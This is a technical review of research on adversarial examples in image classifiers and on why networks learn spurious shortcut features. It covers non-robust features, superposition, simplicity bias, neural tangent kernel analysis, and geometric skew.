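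Engstrom and colleagues accepted that such examples exist but rejected the idea that ordinary attacks add only a trace of useful pattern. They argued that if this were true, a network trained on D_det would mostly follow the visible contents of the images, whereas theirs gave the true label more often than the shifted one. Nakkiran's results agree when the attack limits the perturbation's length, but not when it limits the change to each pixel. Useful patterns were present in both cases, since 23.7% and 33.2% are well above chance, but whether they outweighed the visible contents depended on the attack.

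Nakkiran also built a dataset in which, by his account, no feature is fragile. Each image is all black or all white with slight noise in every pixel, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a classifier that used average brightness would withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel. A network trained on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. The same network had been robust after one pass through the data. Overfitting to wrong labels can therefore make a network vulnerable by itself. Engstrom and colleagues pointed out that networks trained on this dataset do not become vulnerable without the wrong labels or the overfitting, so vulnerability still depends on the data.

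His other objection was that the definition of a useful non-robust feature is vacuous. For any robust feature, someone can write down a second function that gives the same value on every natural image but a different value on slightly altered images that never occur naturally. The second function counts as useful and non-robust, so every dataset has such features by definition. This criticism of the formula is fair, but it does not affect the D_det experiment, which tests whether a network can learn from the perturbations and does not rely on the definition.

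### Learning from another network's mistakes

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) got a similar result without perturbing any images. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, and it reached 63.1% accuracy on the test images. He then used it to relabel the 50,000 training images and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on those images with these wrong labels classified 49.7% of the test images correctly.

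Wallace attributes these results to distillation, in which one network is trained on another's outputs. Even wrong outputs contain information about how the first network classifies images. In a more extreme case, he trained a network to read handwritten digits and used it to label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might get the label "8". A second network trained only on those labeled clothing pictures then read handwritten digits with 91% accuracy. On this view, D_rand and D_det show that a network's mistakes can transmit what it has learned, and perturbing images is just one way to produce mistakes.

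Engstrom and colleagues replied that this supports their account. If the first network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it will mislabel a horse on grass as a frog. A second network trained on that mistake will learn to associate green with frogs, which helps it recognize real frogs. The second network has therefore learned a useful feature from the first. They also noted that Nakkiran's images contain one network's mistakes too, but a second network trained on them learns nothing useful, and that distillation alone does not explain the difference.

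One of Wallace's demonstrations shows that a network can pass on accidents of its training data to another network. He gave 32 random points in a square random labels, so there was no regularity to learn, and trained a small network to memorise them. A second network, trained only on adversarial examples for the first, gave 23 of the 32 points their original labels. The second network was tested on points that the first had memorised. The CIFAR-10 test photographs, however, were new to both networks, so memorised accidents would not help classify them. Wallace's experiments therefore do not undermine the claim that the patterns are useful, but they show that the first network determines which patterns the second one learns.

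### Patterns tied to one way of training

All of these networks learned from labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* whether the patterns are also useful to networks trained without labels. They used three methods of training without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar internal descriptions to two altered versions of the same image. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion training teaches it to remove added noise.

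They made robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 with the filtering procedure of Ilyas and colleagues, used each method to train a network on each version, and then fitted a linear classifier to the network's internal representations. They scored each feature set's relative usefulness by dividing the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy that the same method achieves on the original images. The lowest score across the four methods (the three above and supervised learning) was 0.791 for the robust features but only 0.307 for the non-robust ones. With supervised learning alone, the results of Ilyas and colleagues give similar scores, 0.854 for the robust features and 0.823 for the non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, the non-robust features scored 0.645 under supervised learning and 0.141 under diffusion training.

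Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training and not "real" features. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that someone adds to the training images of one class so that a network will associate the mark with that class. The comparison fails on one point, because the patterns in D_det help to classify ordinary photographs, where a backdoor mark does not occur. The conclusion also depends on how Li and colleagues define a "real" feature, since they count a feature as truly useful only if every method can use it.

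The visible objects in the non-robust images could explain only part of the low scores. Each image still shows an object from an unrelated class, and a method without labels has little reason to represent a faint pattern instead of that object. Li and colleagues also extracted non-robust features from a network trained by contrastive learning, starting from random noise so that the images contained no visible object. A new network trained on these images reached 60.0% accuracy by contrastive learning and only 18.7% by supervised learning, although supervised learning used the labels. The results therefore support the claim that different training objectives lead networks to different fragile patterns, which is narrower than the claim in the paper's title.

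Adversarial examples followed the same division, transferring well between three network designs trained with labels but poorly between networks of the same design trained by different methods. The division is one of degree, though. Examples computed with the full contrastive objective lowered a classifier's accuracy from 78.5% to 70.3%. When Li and colleagues simplified the objective so that it only pushed an image's description away from the original, accuracy fell to 33.2%.

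### Separating shared patterns from one network's faults

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* proposes a test of whether an adversarial example uses a shared pattern or a fault of one network. The researchers train four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and average their outputs. They measure how much this average changes between the original image and the perturbed one, then divide by how much it typically differs between real images of the two classes. A value of 1 means the perturbation affects the other networks as much as a real change of class would. A value near 0 means it hardly affects them, which suggests a fault of the attacked network.

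They checked the measure by applying the small random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in the network's training. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their target label 95% of the time, while 86% of the examples made by Nakkiran's method went back to the original label. Part of this difference may come from Nakkiran's method, which pushes the other networks towards the original label and so may strengthen the evidence for that label.

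The mix of the two kinds depends on how much the attacker can change each pixel. The table gives results for an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. The last column counts successful adversarial examples with a value below 0.10.

| Largest change to a pixel value | Accuracy under attack | Share that hardly affects other networks |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
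| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

The weakest attacks mostly exploit faults specific to one network, but at 8/255, a common limit, nearly all successful attacks change patterns that networks share. This helps reconcile Nakkiran with Ilyas and colleagues, since both kinds of adversarial example exist, but ordinary attacks of the usual strength rarely produce the kind Nakkiran described.

The two weaknesses also have different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network so that its loss stays low even if its weights change slightly. At 1/255, it reduced the share of examples that hardly affect other networks from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the perturbation needed to change the shared patterns still had an average length of 0.38, the same as with ordinary training. Adversarial training raised that length to 1.61.

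The paper applies the same measure to the "robust" training set of Ilyas and colleagues. At 8/255, an adversarially trained network kept 61.6% accuracy, but a network with standard training on a rebuilt robust set kept 2.0%. Li and colleagues had found a similar weakness, with 12.4% accuracy at 4/255 under a stronger set of attacks, and concluded that vulnerability does not come from the data alone. Fewer than 10% of the successful attacks at 8/255 were of the kind that hardly affects other networks, so the network had apparently learned fragile shared patterns again from images meant to exclude them. This is evidence against the explanation that the robust set leaves faults in the network that adversarial training would repair.

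### Fragile parts of visible things

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* suggests why filtering might fail. It proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as the texture of a dog's nose. Robust and non-robust features would then be entangled, so a picture that keeps the visible dog would also keep some non-robust features.

To test this, the researchers trained networks on images like those in D_det and tested them on filtered images in which only robust features should predict the label. If the non-robust features were separate from the visible ones, these networks should do worse than guessing, because their training had paired the visible features with the wrong labels. On nine classes of ImageNet they scored between 22% and 24%, about twice the 11% expected from guessing. The evidence from CIFAR-10 is weak, because the networks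 scored between 11% and 14%, barely above the 10% expected by chance.

Networks also differ more in their fragile features than in their robust ones. An ordinary network classified 58.3% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly when the filter was another ordinary network, but 79.9% when the filter was a network with slight adversarial training. So at least some of the features an ordinary network uses are specific to that network, even when another network has the same design and training data.

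*Natural Jammers* found a similar dependence on the network in unmodified photographs. On 4% to 5% of ImageNet test images, an ordinary network was wrong and an adversarially trained one was right. Removing fine detail from these images corrected 31.8% of the ordinary network's errors. But when the researchers transplanted the fine detail into other images, the network gave those images the same wrong label only 0.17% of the time, so the detail misleads the network only in combination with the rest of the picture. Cropping 2% from the edges removed about a third of the images from this group, but others replaced them, so the group stayed nearly the same size. The paper concludes that the weakness is a property of the model and the data together. This is weaker evidence about fragile features than the D_det experiment, because images near the border between two classes might behave in much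 the same way whatever features the network used.

### Interference between features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) look for the cause of adversarial examples in how a network stores its features. Many researchers think a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of its internal activations. A space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. Superposition means storing more features than the space has dimensions, which forces some of the directions to overlap. The overlap usually does little harm, because most features are absent from any one image.

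An attacker can exploit the overlap, as a small example shows. Suppose a network has two dimensions and stores three features: cat as (1, 0), dog as (0, 1) and grass as (−0.6, 0.8). To read a feature, it multiplies each coordinate of the activation by the matching coordinate of the feature and adds the results. A photograph of a cat gives the activation (1, 0), so the cat reading is 1 and the dog reading is 0. Adding 0.75 times the grass vector moves the activation to (0.55, 0.60). The dog reading is now higher than the cat reading, although nothing in the picture looks more like a dog. With a third dimension, the network could store grass at right angles to both animals, and adding it would change neither reading.

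In general, if feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ (of length 1), the reading for feature j is

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the other features. This sum is the interference. A person would notice the added grass, but an attacker can spread the change over many features. If each of 100 features overlaps with dog by 0.1 and with cat by −0.1, adding 0.06 of each raises the dog reading to 0.6 and lowers the cat reading to 0.4.

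Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in small networks that compress 100 known features into 20 dimensions. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. For real image networks, they had only indirect evidence because they could not change superposition directly and see whether robustness changed. Instead, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds the image network's activations from a few directions at a time. It was more accurate for adversarially trained networks, which suggests that they have less superposition.

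In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) used small classifiers and controlled their number of dimensions. With as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. With fewer dimensions than classes, attacks succeeded and closely matched the perturbations predicted from the overlaps between feature directions. Transfer between networks depended on the training data. When the input features were independent, each network arranged its directions differently and only 5% of attacks transferred, compared with 98% when strong correlations forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement.

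This makes the ensemble measure in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* harder to interpret. The measure counts a pattern as part of the data if the pattern affects other networks, but networks with the same overlaps would also be vulnerable to the same attacks.

### What would separate the two accounts

The data account implies that some features are fragile however a network stores them. For example, a network needs only one direction to store the sum of 10,000 faint pixel differences, but an attacker can still reverse that sum. Stevinson and colleagues hold that the same feature can be robust or fragile depending on whether its direction overlaps with those that affect the decision. The clearest test would be to reduce superposition in a real image network while keeping its training data and accuracy the same. If the network stayed as easy to fool, superposition would not be the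 main cause.

Stevinson and colleagues came closest to this by narrowing the last layer of image networks trained on CIFAR-10. With two dimensions for the ten classes, the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects on other classes with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16, yet attacks still succeeded. Something other than overlap in the last layer must explain those attacks, either superposition in earlier layers or fragile patterns in the photographs. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.

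The D_det result is also a problem for an account based on interference alone. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features. But if a perturbation added grass to photographs of cats labeled "dog", a new network trained on them would learn that grass indicates a dog. This would help it classify real photographs only if dogs often appear on grass, or if the perturbation also contained faint evidence of dogs, and either would be a fact about the photographs. Researchers could test the interference account by repeating the D_det experiment in small networks whose features are all known and robust. If the new network still learned the right classes, interference could produce the effect without any fragile pattern in the data.

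### What both sides accept

Nakkiran concludes from his experiments that "standard PGD finds features, but bugs are abundant as well". Engstrom and colleagues also accept that faults such as overfitting can cause adversarial examples, and that some network designs might not learn the useful patterns. Both sides can therefore agree that ordinary attacks often change patterns that help classify real photographs, and that the network and its training objective determine which of those patterns it uses.

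## Why do networks learn the easy feature first?

In the bird example, if shape gave the right label for every training image, the most accurate classifier would ignore the background. Networks can still rely on the background, because what they learn also depends on how easily they can extract each feature from the pixels. Gradient training tends to find simple functions early, and it often stops there. This tendency is called simplicity bias.

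Early in training, a network behaves much like a weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose one input is +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds. Any positive weight on it lowers the loss at once. A second input is 0 for landbirds and, for waterbirds, is +1 or −1 equally often. It also determines the class perfectly, but it averages 0 in both classes, so neither a positive nor a negative weight helps. To use this input, the network first has to develop hidden units that respond to its distance from zero. By then, the network may have removed most of its error using the easier input, leaving little error to drive further learning.

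### Slabs and joined images

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested how strong this bias is by building datasets in which they knew every feature and how simple it was. They measured a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best possible accuracy using that feature alone.

| Feature | Where the two classes lie | Pieces needed | Best accuracy |
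|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | One from −1 to −0.1, the other from 0.1 to 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Noisy linear | The same, but 10% of examples fall between −0.1 and 0.1 whatever their class | 1 | 95% |
| 5-slab | Five bands that alternate between the classes | 4 | 100% |
| 7-slab | Seven bands that alternate between the classes | 6 | 100% |

One dataset had one linear feature and 49 five-slab features. Each of these 50 features predicted the label perfectly. The researchers trained several kinds of network on the dataset, then ran randomisation tests in which they shuffled some features and measured AUC. AUC is 1.0 if the network's scores rank every example of one class above every example of the other, and 0.5 if the ranking is no better than chance. Shuffling the linear feature lowered AUC to 0.5, while shuffling all 49 slab features left it at 1.0 and left the distribution of the network's raw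 scores essentially unchanged.

The networks could learn the slab features. When Shah and colleagues removed the linear feature, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy using only the slabs. But when the linear feature was present, a wide network used it and ignored 249 slab features. Networks also preferred the simpler feature when neither type was linear. In a dataset with one 5-slab feature and many 7-slab features, they used only the 5-slab feature.

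They found the same pattern in images that joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph. One class paired the digit zero with a car, and the other the digit one with a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digit, and shuffling the photographs did not change their accuracy. One of these networks scored 95.4% when trained on the photographs alone. The digit was therefore somewhat more predictive as well as simpler, so this test isolates the effect of simplicity less well than the slabs do.

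The noisy linear feature provides a harder test, because a network that uses it loses accuracy. Shah and colleagues combined it with 7-slab features that predicted the label perfectly. Networks with one or two hidden layers scored 94% to 95% on new examples and 98.4% to 99.9% on their training examples. Shuffling the noisy feature reduced their accuracy on new examples to chance. The networks had apparently memorised most of the training examples for which the noisy feature predicted the wrong label, instead of using the slab features to classify them. A search over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not change these results.

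Ignoring the more complex features would also make a network easy to attack. On the dataset with 49 slabs, an attacker could fool the networks by adding the same small perturbation to every input, and 99.6% of that perturbation was in the linear feature. To fool a classifier that averaged all 50 features, the attacker would have to change many of them at once, with a perturbation on the order of √50, or about seven, times longer. This route to adversarial examples differs from the one Ilyas and colleagues described, because the attacked feature need not itself be fragile. Shah and colleagues conjecture that the same happens with real photographs, on the further assumption that spurious features in real data tend to be the simple ones.

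### Proofs for one hidden layer

Mathematical results for networks with one hidden layer cover both the start and the end of training. Shah and colleagues analysed data with one linear feature, one 3-slab feature and many noise inputs. After a fixed number of large gradient steps, the network classifies almost perfectly. Its weights on the linear feature are then larger than its weights on the slab feature by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs. The slab weights have hardly moved from their random starting values. This holds even if the gap between the classes is much narrower along the linear feature than along the slab feature.

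Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, studied where training ends up. They define simplicity bias without counting pieces. A network has it if three conditions hold:

- The network's output depends on only a few directions in the space of inputs.
- Replacing the rest of an input with the rest of another leaves the output almost unchanged.
- A separate network trained only on the discarded part still classifies accurately.

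The last condition matters because there is nothing wrong with ignoring directions that contain no useful information.

Morwani and colleagues' theorem assumes that the features are independent of one another within each class. One feature separates the classes with a single threshold. At least one other separates them perfectly but needs a more complicated boundary, and none of the rest can separate them with a single threshold. If the network is infinitely wide and its training converges, it ends up relying only on the feature that needs one threshold, however many other useful features there are. The proof uses the fact that such training finds the widest possible margin between the classes for weights of a given size. The result applies when the hidden units change substantially during training, as they usually do in practice. Morwani and colleagues also found that networks trained on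 two sets of real images depended on only a few input directions.

In both proofs, the simple feature is right on every training example. Once the network uses it, there are no mistakes left for another feature to correct. Real shortcuts, such as image backgrounds, usually leave some mistakes, and the proofs don't cover that case.

### Predictivity and availability

The number of pieces in a boundary is also only one of the things that can make a feature easy to learn. A lake is not obviously simpler to recognise than a duck, but it usually fills more of the picture. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, therefore separated a feature's predictivity, which is how often it gives the right label by itself, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. They made data in which they could vary the two independently:

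1. For each example, they chose a class and drew one number for the core feature and another for the shortcut. Each number followed a bell curve centred at +μ for one class and −μ for the other, with standard deviation 1. A larger μ makes the feature more predictive. For example, μ = 1.28 gives a predictivity of 90%, and μ = 1.04 gives 85%.
2. They multiplied each number by an amplification factor, which sets its availability, and by a random direction in a space of 100 dimensions.
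3. They added the two results to get the input. In some experiments they first passed a feature through several random network layers, so that a trained network would have to undo those layers to recover it.

Amplifying a feature would not change an ideal statistical learner's answers. Suppose, as in the experiments, that the core feature has a predictivity of 90%, the shortcut has 85%, and the two have a within-class correlation of 0.6. The best classifier weights the core feature about 2.5 times as heavily as the shortcut and is right 90.7% of the time. Multiplying the shortcut by 64 makes its weight in the best classifier 64 times smaller, and the answers stay the same.

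Trained networks relied more on amplified features than the best classifier did. Hermann and colleagues define shortcut bias as how much more closely a network's answers follow the shortcut than the core feature, minus the same quantity for the best classifier. When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive than the core feature. When the shortcut was 85% predictive and amplified 64 times more than the core feature, the bias grew with the number of layers. Networks without nonlinear units had little bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

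The researchers found a similar result with pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square. Each shape's colour was a feature, and they varied its availability by changing the shape's size. An ordinary image network relied too much on the larger shape's colour, even when it was less predictive than the smaller shape's.

Hermann and colleagues derived a rule for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common nonlinearity: the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of amplification and μ. For example, it becomes more sensitive to a shortcut with 85% predictivity than to a core feature with 90% once the shortcut's amplification is about 1.24 times the core feature's (1.28/1.04). This difference doesn't arise in a linear network. The derivation assumes that the examples in each class lie close together and replaces the network's kernel with a simpler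 approximation. The difference in sensitivity appears only in the ninth derivative, so the rule predicts which feature the network is more sensitive to but not by how much.

They tested whether this happens with photographs using Waterbirds, a dataset of birds placed on land or water backgrounds. The bird predicted the label 99% of the time, and they varied how often the background did. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds in front of the wrong background fell much more than it would have for the best possible classifier. Accuracy on these images rose when the bird was made larger, or when patches of the background or its colour were removed. The drop was too large to be explained only by how well each feature predicted the label, so the background's availability also contributed.

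### The neural tangent kernel

Mathematicians can calculate the order in which a network learns its features if the network is wide enough. They use the neural tangent kernel, which describes how much a training step on one input changes the network's output on another. For inputs x and x′ and parameters θⱼ, it is

K(x, x′) = Σ (∂f(x)/∂θⱼ) · (∂f(x′)/∂θⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the parameters. The kernel's eigenfunctions are patterns of output across the training examples that training changes independently of one another. If the loss is squared error and the kernel stays constant, as it does in an infinitely wide network with suitable starting weights, the share of the initial error that remains along eigenfunction i after time t is

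e^(−ηλᵢt)

where η is the learning rate and λᵢ is the eigenvalue of that eigenfunction. Error shrinks fastest along the eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues, which people call the top eigenfunctions.

The bird example shows this with two directions. Suppose shape now predicts the label correctly in every image, and background still does in 95%. A linear model receives shape as +1 or −1 and background as +3 or −3, because the background fills more of the picture. It should output +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds. The kernel has an eigenvalue of 9.83 for a direction that is mostly background, and 0.17 for a direction that is roughly shape minus background. The table below shows training with a learning rate of 1 and starting weights of zero. Its last two columns give the output for a waterbird.

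| Time | Error left, mostly background | Error left, shape minus background | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37% | 98% | 0.58 | −0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 92% | 0.92 | −0.60 |
| 3 | 0% | 59% | 0.96 | −0.04 |
| 10 | 0% | 18% | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| 30 | 0% | 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.99 |

By time 0.5, the model classifies every bird on a matching background correctly and the rest wrongly, which gives it 95% accuracy. It classifies the mismatched birds correctly only from about time 3.2. Part of this delay comes from the background's larger scale. The rest comes from the fact that shape and background point to different labels in only 5% of the images, so few examples show which cue is reliable. If the two cues were unrelated, the eigenvalues would be 9 and 1, a ratio of 9 rather than 56.

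The classifier switches from following the background at time 3 to following shape by time 30. In this linear model, the background's scale affects what the model learns first but not the final classifier, as Hermann and colleagues found for linear networks. A nonlinear network may never make this correction, because it can memorise the mismatched images instead. The networks of Shah and colleagues apparently did this with the examples that their noisy feature misclassified.

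### Shortcuts as top eigenfunctions

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that shortcut features are the eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues. They analysed a linear network trained on clusters of examples, where most examples belong to clusters that share the shortcut. An eigenfunction that points towards a large cluster has a larger eigenvalue, so the network learns it sooner. They then mapped which pixels each eigenfunction of a small nonlinear image network depended on. On Waterbirds, the top eigenfunctions responded to the background. When the task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, they responded to the edges of the face or the background instead of the hair.

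They also calculated how much influence each feature has after training. Suppose two clusters contain 95% and 5% of the examples, and their centres lie in perpendicular directions, each at distance 1 from the origin. If the examples in each cluster have a variance of 0.01, the network's final weights along the two centres are 0.99 and 0.83. If the variance is 1, the weights are 0.49 and 0.05. At the higher variance, relying on the small cluster's direction adds noise to the output for every example, which outweighs the gain on 5% of them. Majority groups can therefore keep their larger influence after training converges.

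This is consistent with the finding that linear networks have little shortcut bias, because Hermann and colleagues count as bias only the reliance on a shortcut that exceeds the best classifier's. The final weights that Lim and colleagues derive are the best a linear model can have under squared error for those data, so the reliance they produce would not count as bias. Statistics can explain that reliance, but not the excess reliance in nonlinear networks.

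The evidence from larger networks is less direct. Lim and colleagues measured how closely different labellings of the images aligned with the top eigenfunctions of a pretrained ResNet-18's kernel. On Waterbirds and the celebrity photographs, "shortcut labels" aligned better than the true labels. However, the researchers found these shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions and looking for a rule that matched them, so the labels would be expected to align with its kernel anyway. A test on handwritten digits with a small patch in the corner avoids this problem, because the researchers set the patch's size themselves. As they enlarged the patch from one pixel to seven by seven, the label it indicated aligned better with the kernel.

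A large eigenvalue also does not guarantee a large final influence. In the linear analysis, moving a cluster's centre further from the origin raises its eigenvalue but can lower its final weight, because a smaller weight then produces the same output. The account therefore predicts which features a network learns first better than which it ends up using.

### Differences between networks and training methods

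Recent work suggests that the strength of simplicity bias depends on the network's design. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared a plain fully connected network with a small Transformer, the design behind most language models. Both learned parity features, which are strings of d bits whose label depends on whether a hidden half of the positions contains an odd or even number of ones. Knowing all but one of those bits reveals nothing about the label, so the network can make little progress until it has found the whole set. A longer string makes the feature less available, and random errors make it less predictive.

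The Transformer handled errors better than the plain network but did worse on long strings. With 8,000 training examples, both networks reliably learned strings of 16 bits. Ten times as much data raised the plain network's limit to 22 bits. The Transformer did worse on the larger dataset when trained for the same number of steps. At 18 bits and 80,000 examples, it scored 50.6% even on its training data. When Paren trained it for ten times as many steps, it reached 100% on both training and test data, so it had the capacity to learn the task but needed more training.

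Neither network always relied on the easier feature. When the data contained one feature with 8 bits and 85% predictivity and another whose length and predictivity varied, both networks learned to use the more predictive one once they had at least 80,000 examples. In a harder dataset, five short features were each right 60% of the time, and one long feature was always right. With 8,000 examples, both networks usually failed to use the long feature when it had 10 or more bits. Given an unlimited supply of new examples, the plain network improved, but the Transformer often got worse. These results suggest that networks can neglect a harder feature to different degrees, with the complete neglect Shah and colleagues observed at one extreme, and that the amount of data and training can determine the degree.

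The comparison between the designs is rough because, at the same width setting, the Transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the plain network, and the two used different learning rates and regularisation. Paren attributes the differences to these whole set-ups. Natural images or text may not behave like parities.

The training method may also affect how strongly a network favours the easy feature. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained networks on coloured digits, where the colour matched the class in 90% of the images. Colour accounted for 25.4% of the variation in the pixels and the digit's class for 16.6%. The networks learned colour quickly, but the digit later became dominant. Adding random noise to the images increased the bias towards colour, while using a smaller batch of images for each gradient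 step reduced it.

One theory models each training image as a player that can reinforce either a "core" or a "shortcut" part of the network, and that increasingly reinforces whichever part lowers its own loss. In this model, all the players eventually reinforce the shortcut part if every training step uses all the images, but they all reinforce the core part if each step uses a small random batch. This conclusion depends on strong assumptions, including that the network already contains separate parts for the two features.

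The difference in their accuracy figures is also much smaller than the theory suggests. On new images with the same mix of colours, the network trained on all images at once scored 97.1%, and the one trained on batches of 128 scored 98.1%. A network that used only colour would score 90%. Even if all the mistakes were on the 10% of images with misleading colours, the full-batch network would have classified 71% of those correctly, compared with 81% for the other network. Batch size alone is therefore unlikely to determine which feature a network uses. Shah and colleagues included batch size in their search over training settings, and their networks still relied only on the noisy linear feature.

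### What counts as simple

Researchers have no agreed measure of simplicity. Paren lists several measures besides the number of pieces in the boundary and the number of input directions. Some researchers call a feature simple if it varies slowly across the input, if a small network can learn it, or if a linear classifier can read it from an untrained network. Others use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes the feature. Paren expects most of these measures to agree in practice because they all reflect how much information it takes to describe a function.

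Measures of simplicity can disagree. The parity of 20 known bits is simple by program length, because one line of code computes it. It is complex by most other measures, because changing any single bit changes the answer and no linear classifier can compute it from the bits. Parity is also hard to learn by gradient training, so program length alone is a poor guide to what a network will learn first. Counting the pieces of a feature's boundary can mislead too, because multiplying the feature by 64 can change which feature a network relies on without changing the count. Availability avoids these conflicts because it describes how easily a given network learns a feature. But it has to be measured independently, because inferring that a feature was available from the fact that the network used it is circular.

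Simplicity bias also helps networks classify new inputs from the same source. The networks in Paren's experiment trained on at most 8,000 of the 65,536 possible 16-bit strings. Any labelling of the remaining strings would have fit the training data equally well, but both networks learned the parity rule and classified new strings perfectly. Without some bias towards regular functions, nothing would have favoured that rule over memorisation.

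This helps only if the rule people want is among the simple ones. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained Transformers on strings in which some bits were wrong and tested them on clean strings. The Transformers recovered several parity and majority rules, while LSTMs, an older design, failed with even modest noise. But the Transformers usually failed when the rule was an arbitrary table of answers for a few of the bits. When bits are noisy, the best guess at the label averages over the possible original strings, and this average is often a smoother function than the true rule. The Transformers tended to learn the smoother function, so they gave wrong answers on the clean strings.

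## Why does a classifier keep using a spurious feature when the core feature suffices?

Simplicity bias helps explain why a network learns a spurious feature early, but not why it keeps using the feature when the core feature alone classifies every training image correctly. Any weight on the background then makes birds on the wrong background harder to classify. The linear model in the previous section had dropped the background by the end of training. But that model used squared error, while most classifiers use logistic loss or its multiclass version, cross-entropy.

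Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, looked for causes that remain even when the task is very easy. They considered only tasks that meet five conditions:

- The core features determine the label in every setting.
- The core features have the same distribution in every setting.
- Within each class, the spurious feature is independent of the core features.
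- The spurious feature takes only two values in training, +B and −B.
- The input lists the core and spurious features separately, so the classifier does not have to disentangle them.

Each condition rules out a simpler cause of failure. The first, for example, rules out cases where the most accurate classifier has to use the background. Nagarajan and colleagues found that a linear classifier can still rely on the spurious feature for two reasons, which they call geometric skew and statistical skew.

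### Geometric skew

An example's margin is the model's output multiplied by the label (+1 or −1), so it is positive when the answer is right. Logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−margin)), keeps falling as the margin grows but never reaches zero. Gradient descent therefore keeps enlarging a linear classifier's weights even after the classifier gets every training example right. The direction of the weights slowly approaches that of the max-margin classifier, whose weights have the smallest ℓ₂ norm of any that give every example a margin of at least 1.

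The max-margin classifier does not always use the spurious feature. Suppose the core input equals the label y, and the spurious input equals y for most examples and −y for the rest. A margin of at least 1 requires w_core + w_sp ≥ 1 on the majority and w_core − w_sp ≥ 1 on the minority. The smallest weights that satisfy both are w_core = 1 and w_sp = 0.

Real core features vary more than this, because some birds are harder to recognise by shape than others. Suppose the core input always has the right sign, but its smallest size is 0.1 among the many majority examples and 1 among the few minority examples. A classifier that uses only the core input needs a weight of 10 to give every example a margin of at least 1. Weights of 1.82 on the core input and 0.82 on the spurious input achieve the same margin with a norm of only 2.0, so the max-margin classifier uses both. It mislabels any new bird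 on the wrong background whose core input is smaller than 0.45 in size, while the core-only classifier labels that bird correctly.

Geometric skew is this difference between the norms needed to fit the minority and the whole training set. Nagarajan and colleagues measure it with κ, the norm needed to fit the minority from core features alone, divided by the norm needed to fit all the examples in the same way. For B = 1, their theorem is approximately

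1 − 2√κ ≤ w_sp ≤ 1/κ − 1

The exact version has extra terms, which are small if the core-only classifier needs large weights. The lower bound also requires the norm for the minority to be less than about half the norm for the majority. As the minority shrinks, κ approaches 0 and the spurious weight rises to about 1 or more. Reversing the spurious feature then lowers an example's margin by about 2, which is enough to misclassify an example whose margin was 1.

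Nagarajan and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, with 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other. They turned each image into 50,000 random features, which made the classes linearly separable, and added one spurious number. The norm needed to fit the digits grew with the number of training examples, which their argument depends on. They do not prove why it grew, but suspect the reason is that larger samples contain rarer and harder examples. When they reversed the spurious number in testing, the max-margin classifier's accuracy fell further the more strongly that number had predicted the label in training.

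Geometric skew may also explain a less obvious failure, which occurs even when the spurious feature is independent of the label. In one experiment, a ResNet learned to tell cats from dogs in images tinted blue or green, with the colour chosen independently of the animal. Only about 20 of the 18,000 training images were greenish. When every test image was greenish, accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points.

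The difference between the two colour channels predicted the label, even though the colour itself did not. A bluish image had 95% of the picture's brightness in one channel and 5% in the other, and a greenish image had the reverse. Adding the channels gives the original picture either way, so the sum is a core feature. Subtracting them gives 0.9 times the picture for bluish images and −0.9 times for greenish ones. A classifier can use this difference to increase its margin on nearly all the training images, but the difference points to the wrong animal in greenish ones. The drop was smaller when a tenth of the training images were greenish. This explanation is plausible but not proven, because it extends a theorem about linear classifiers to a deep network.

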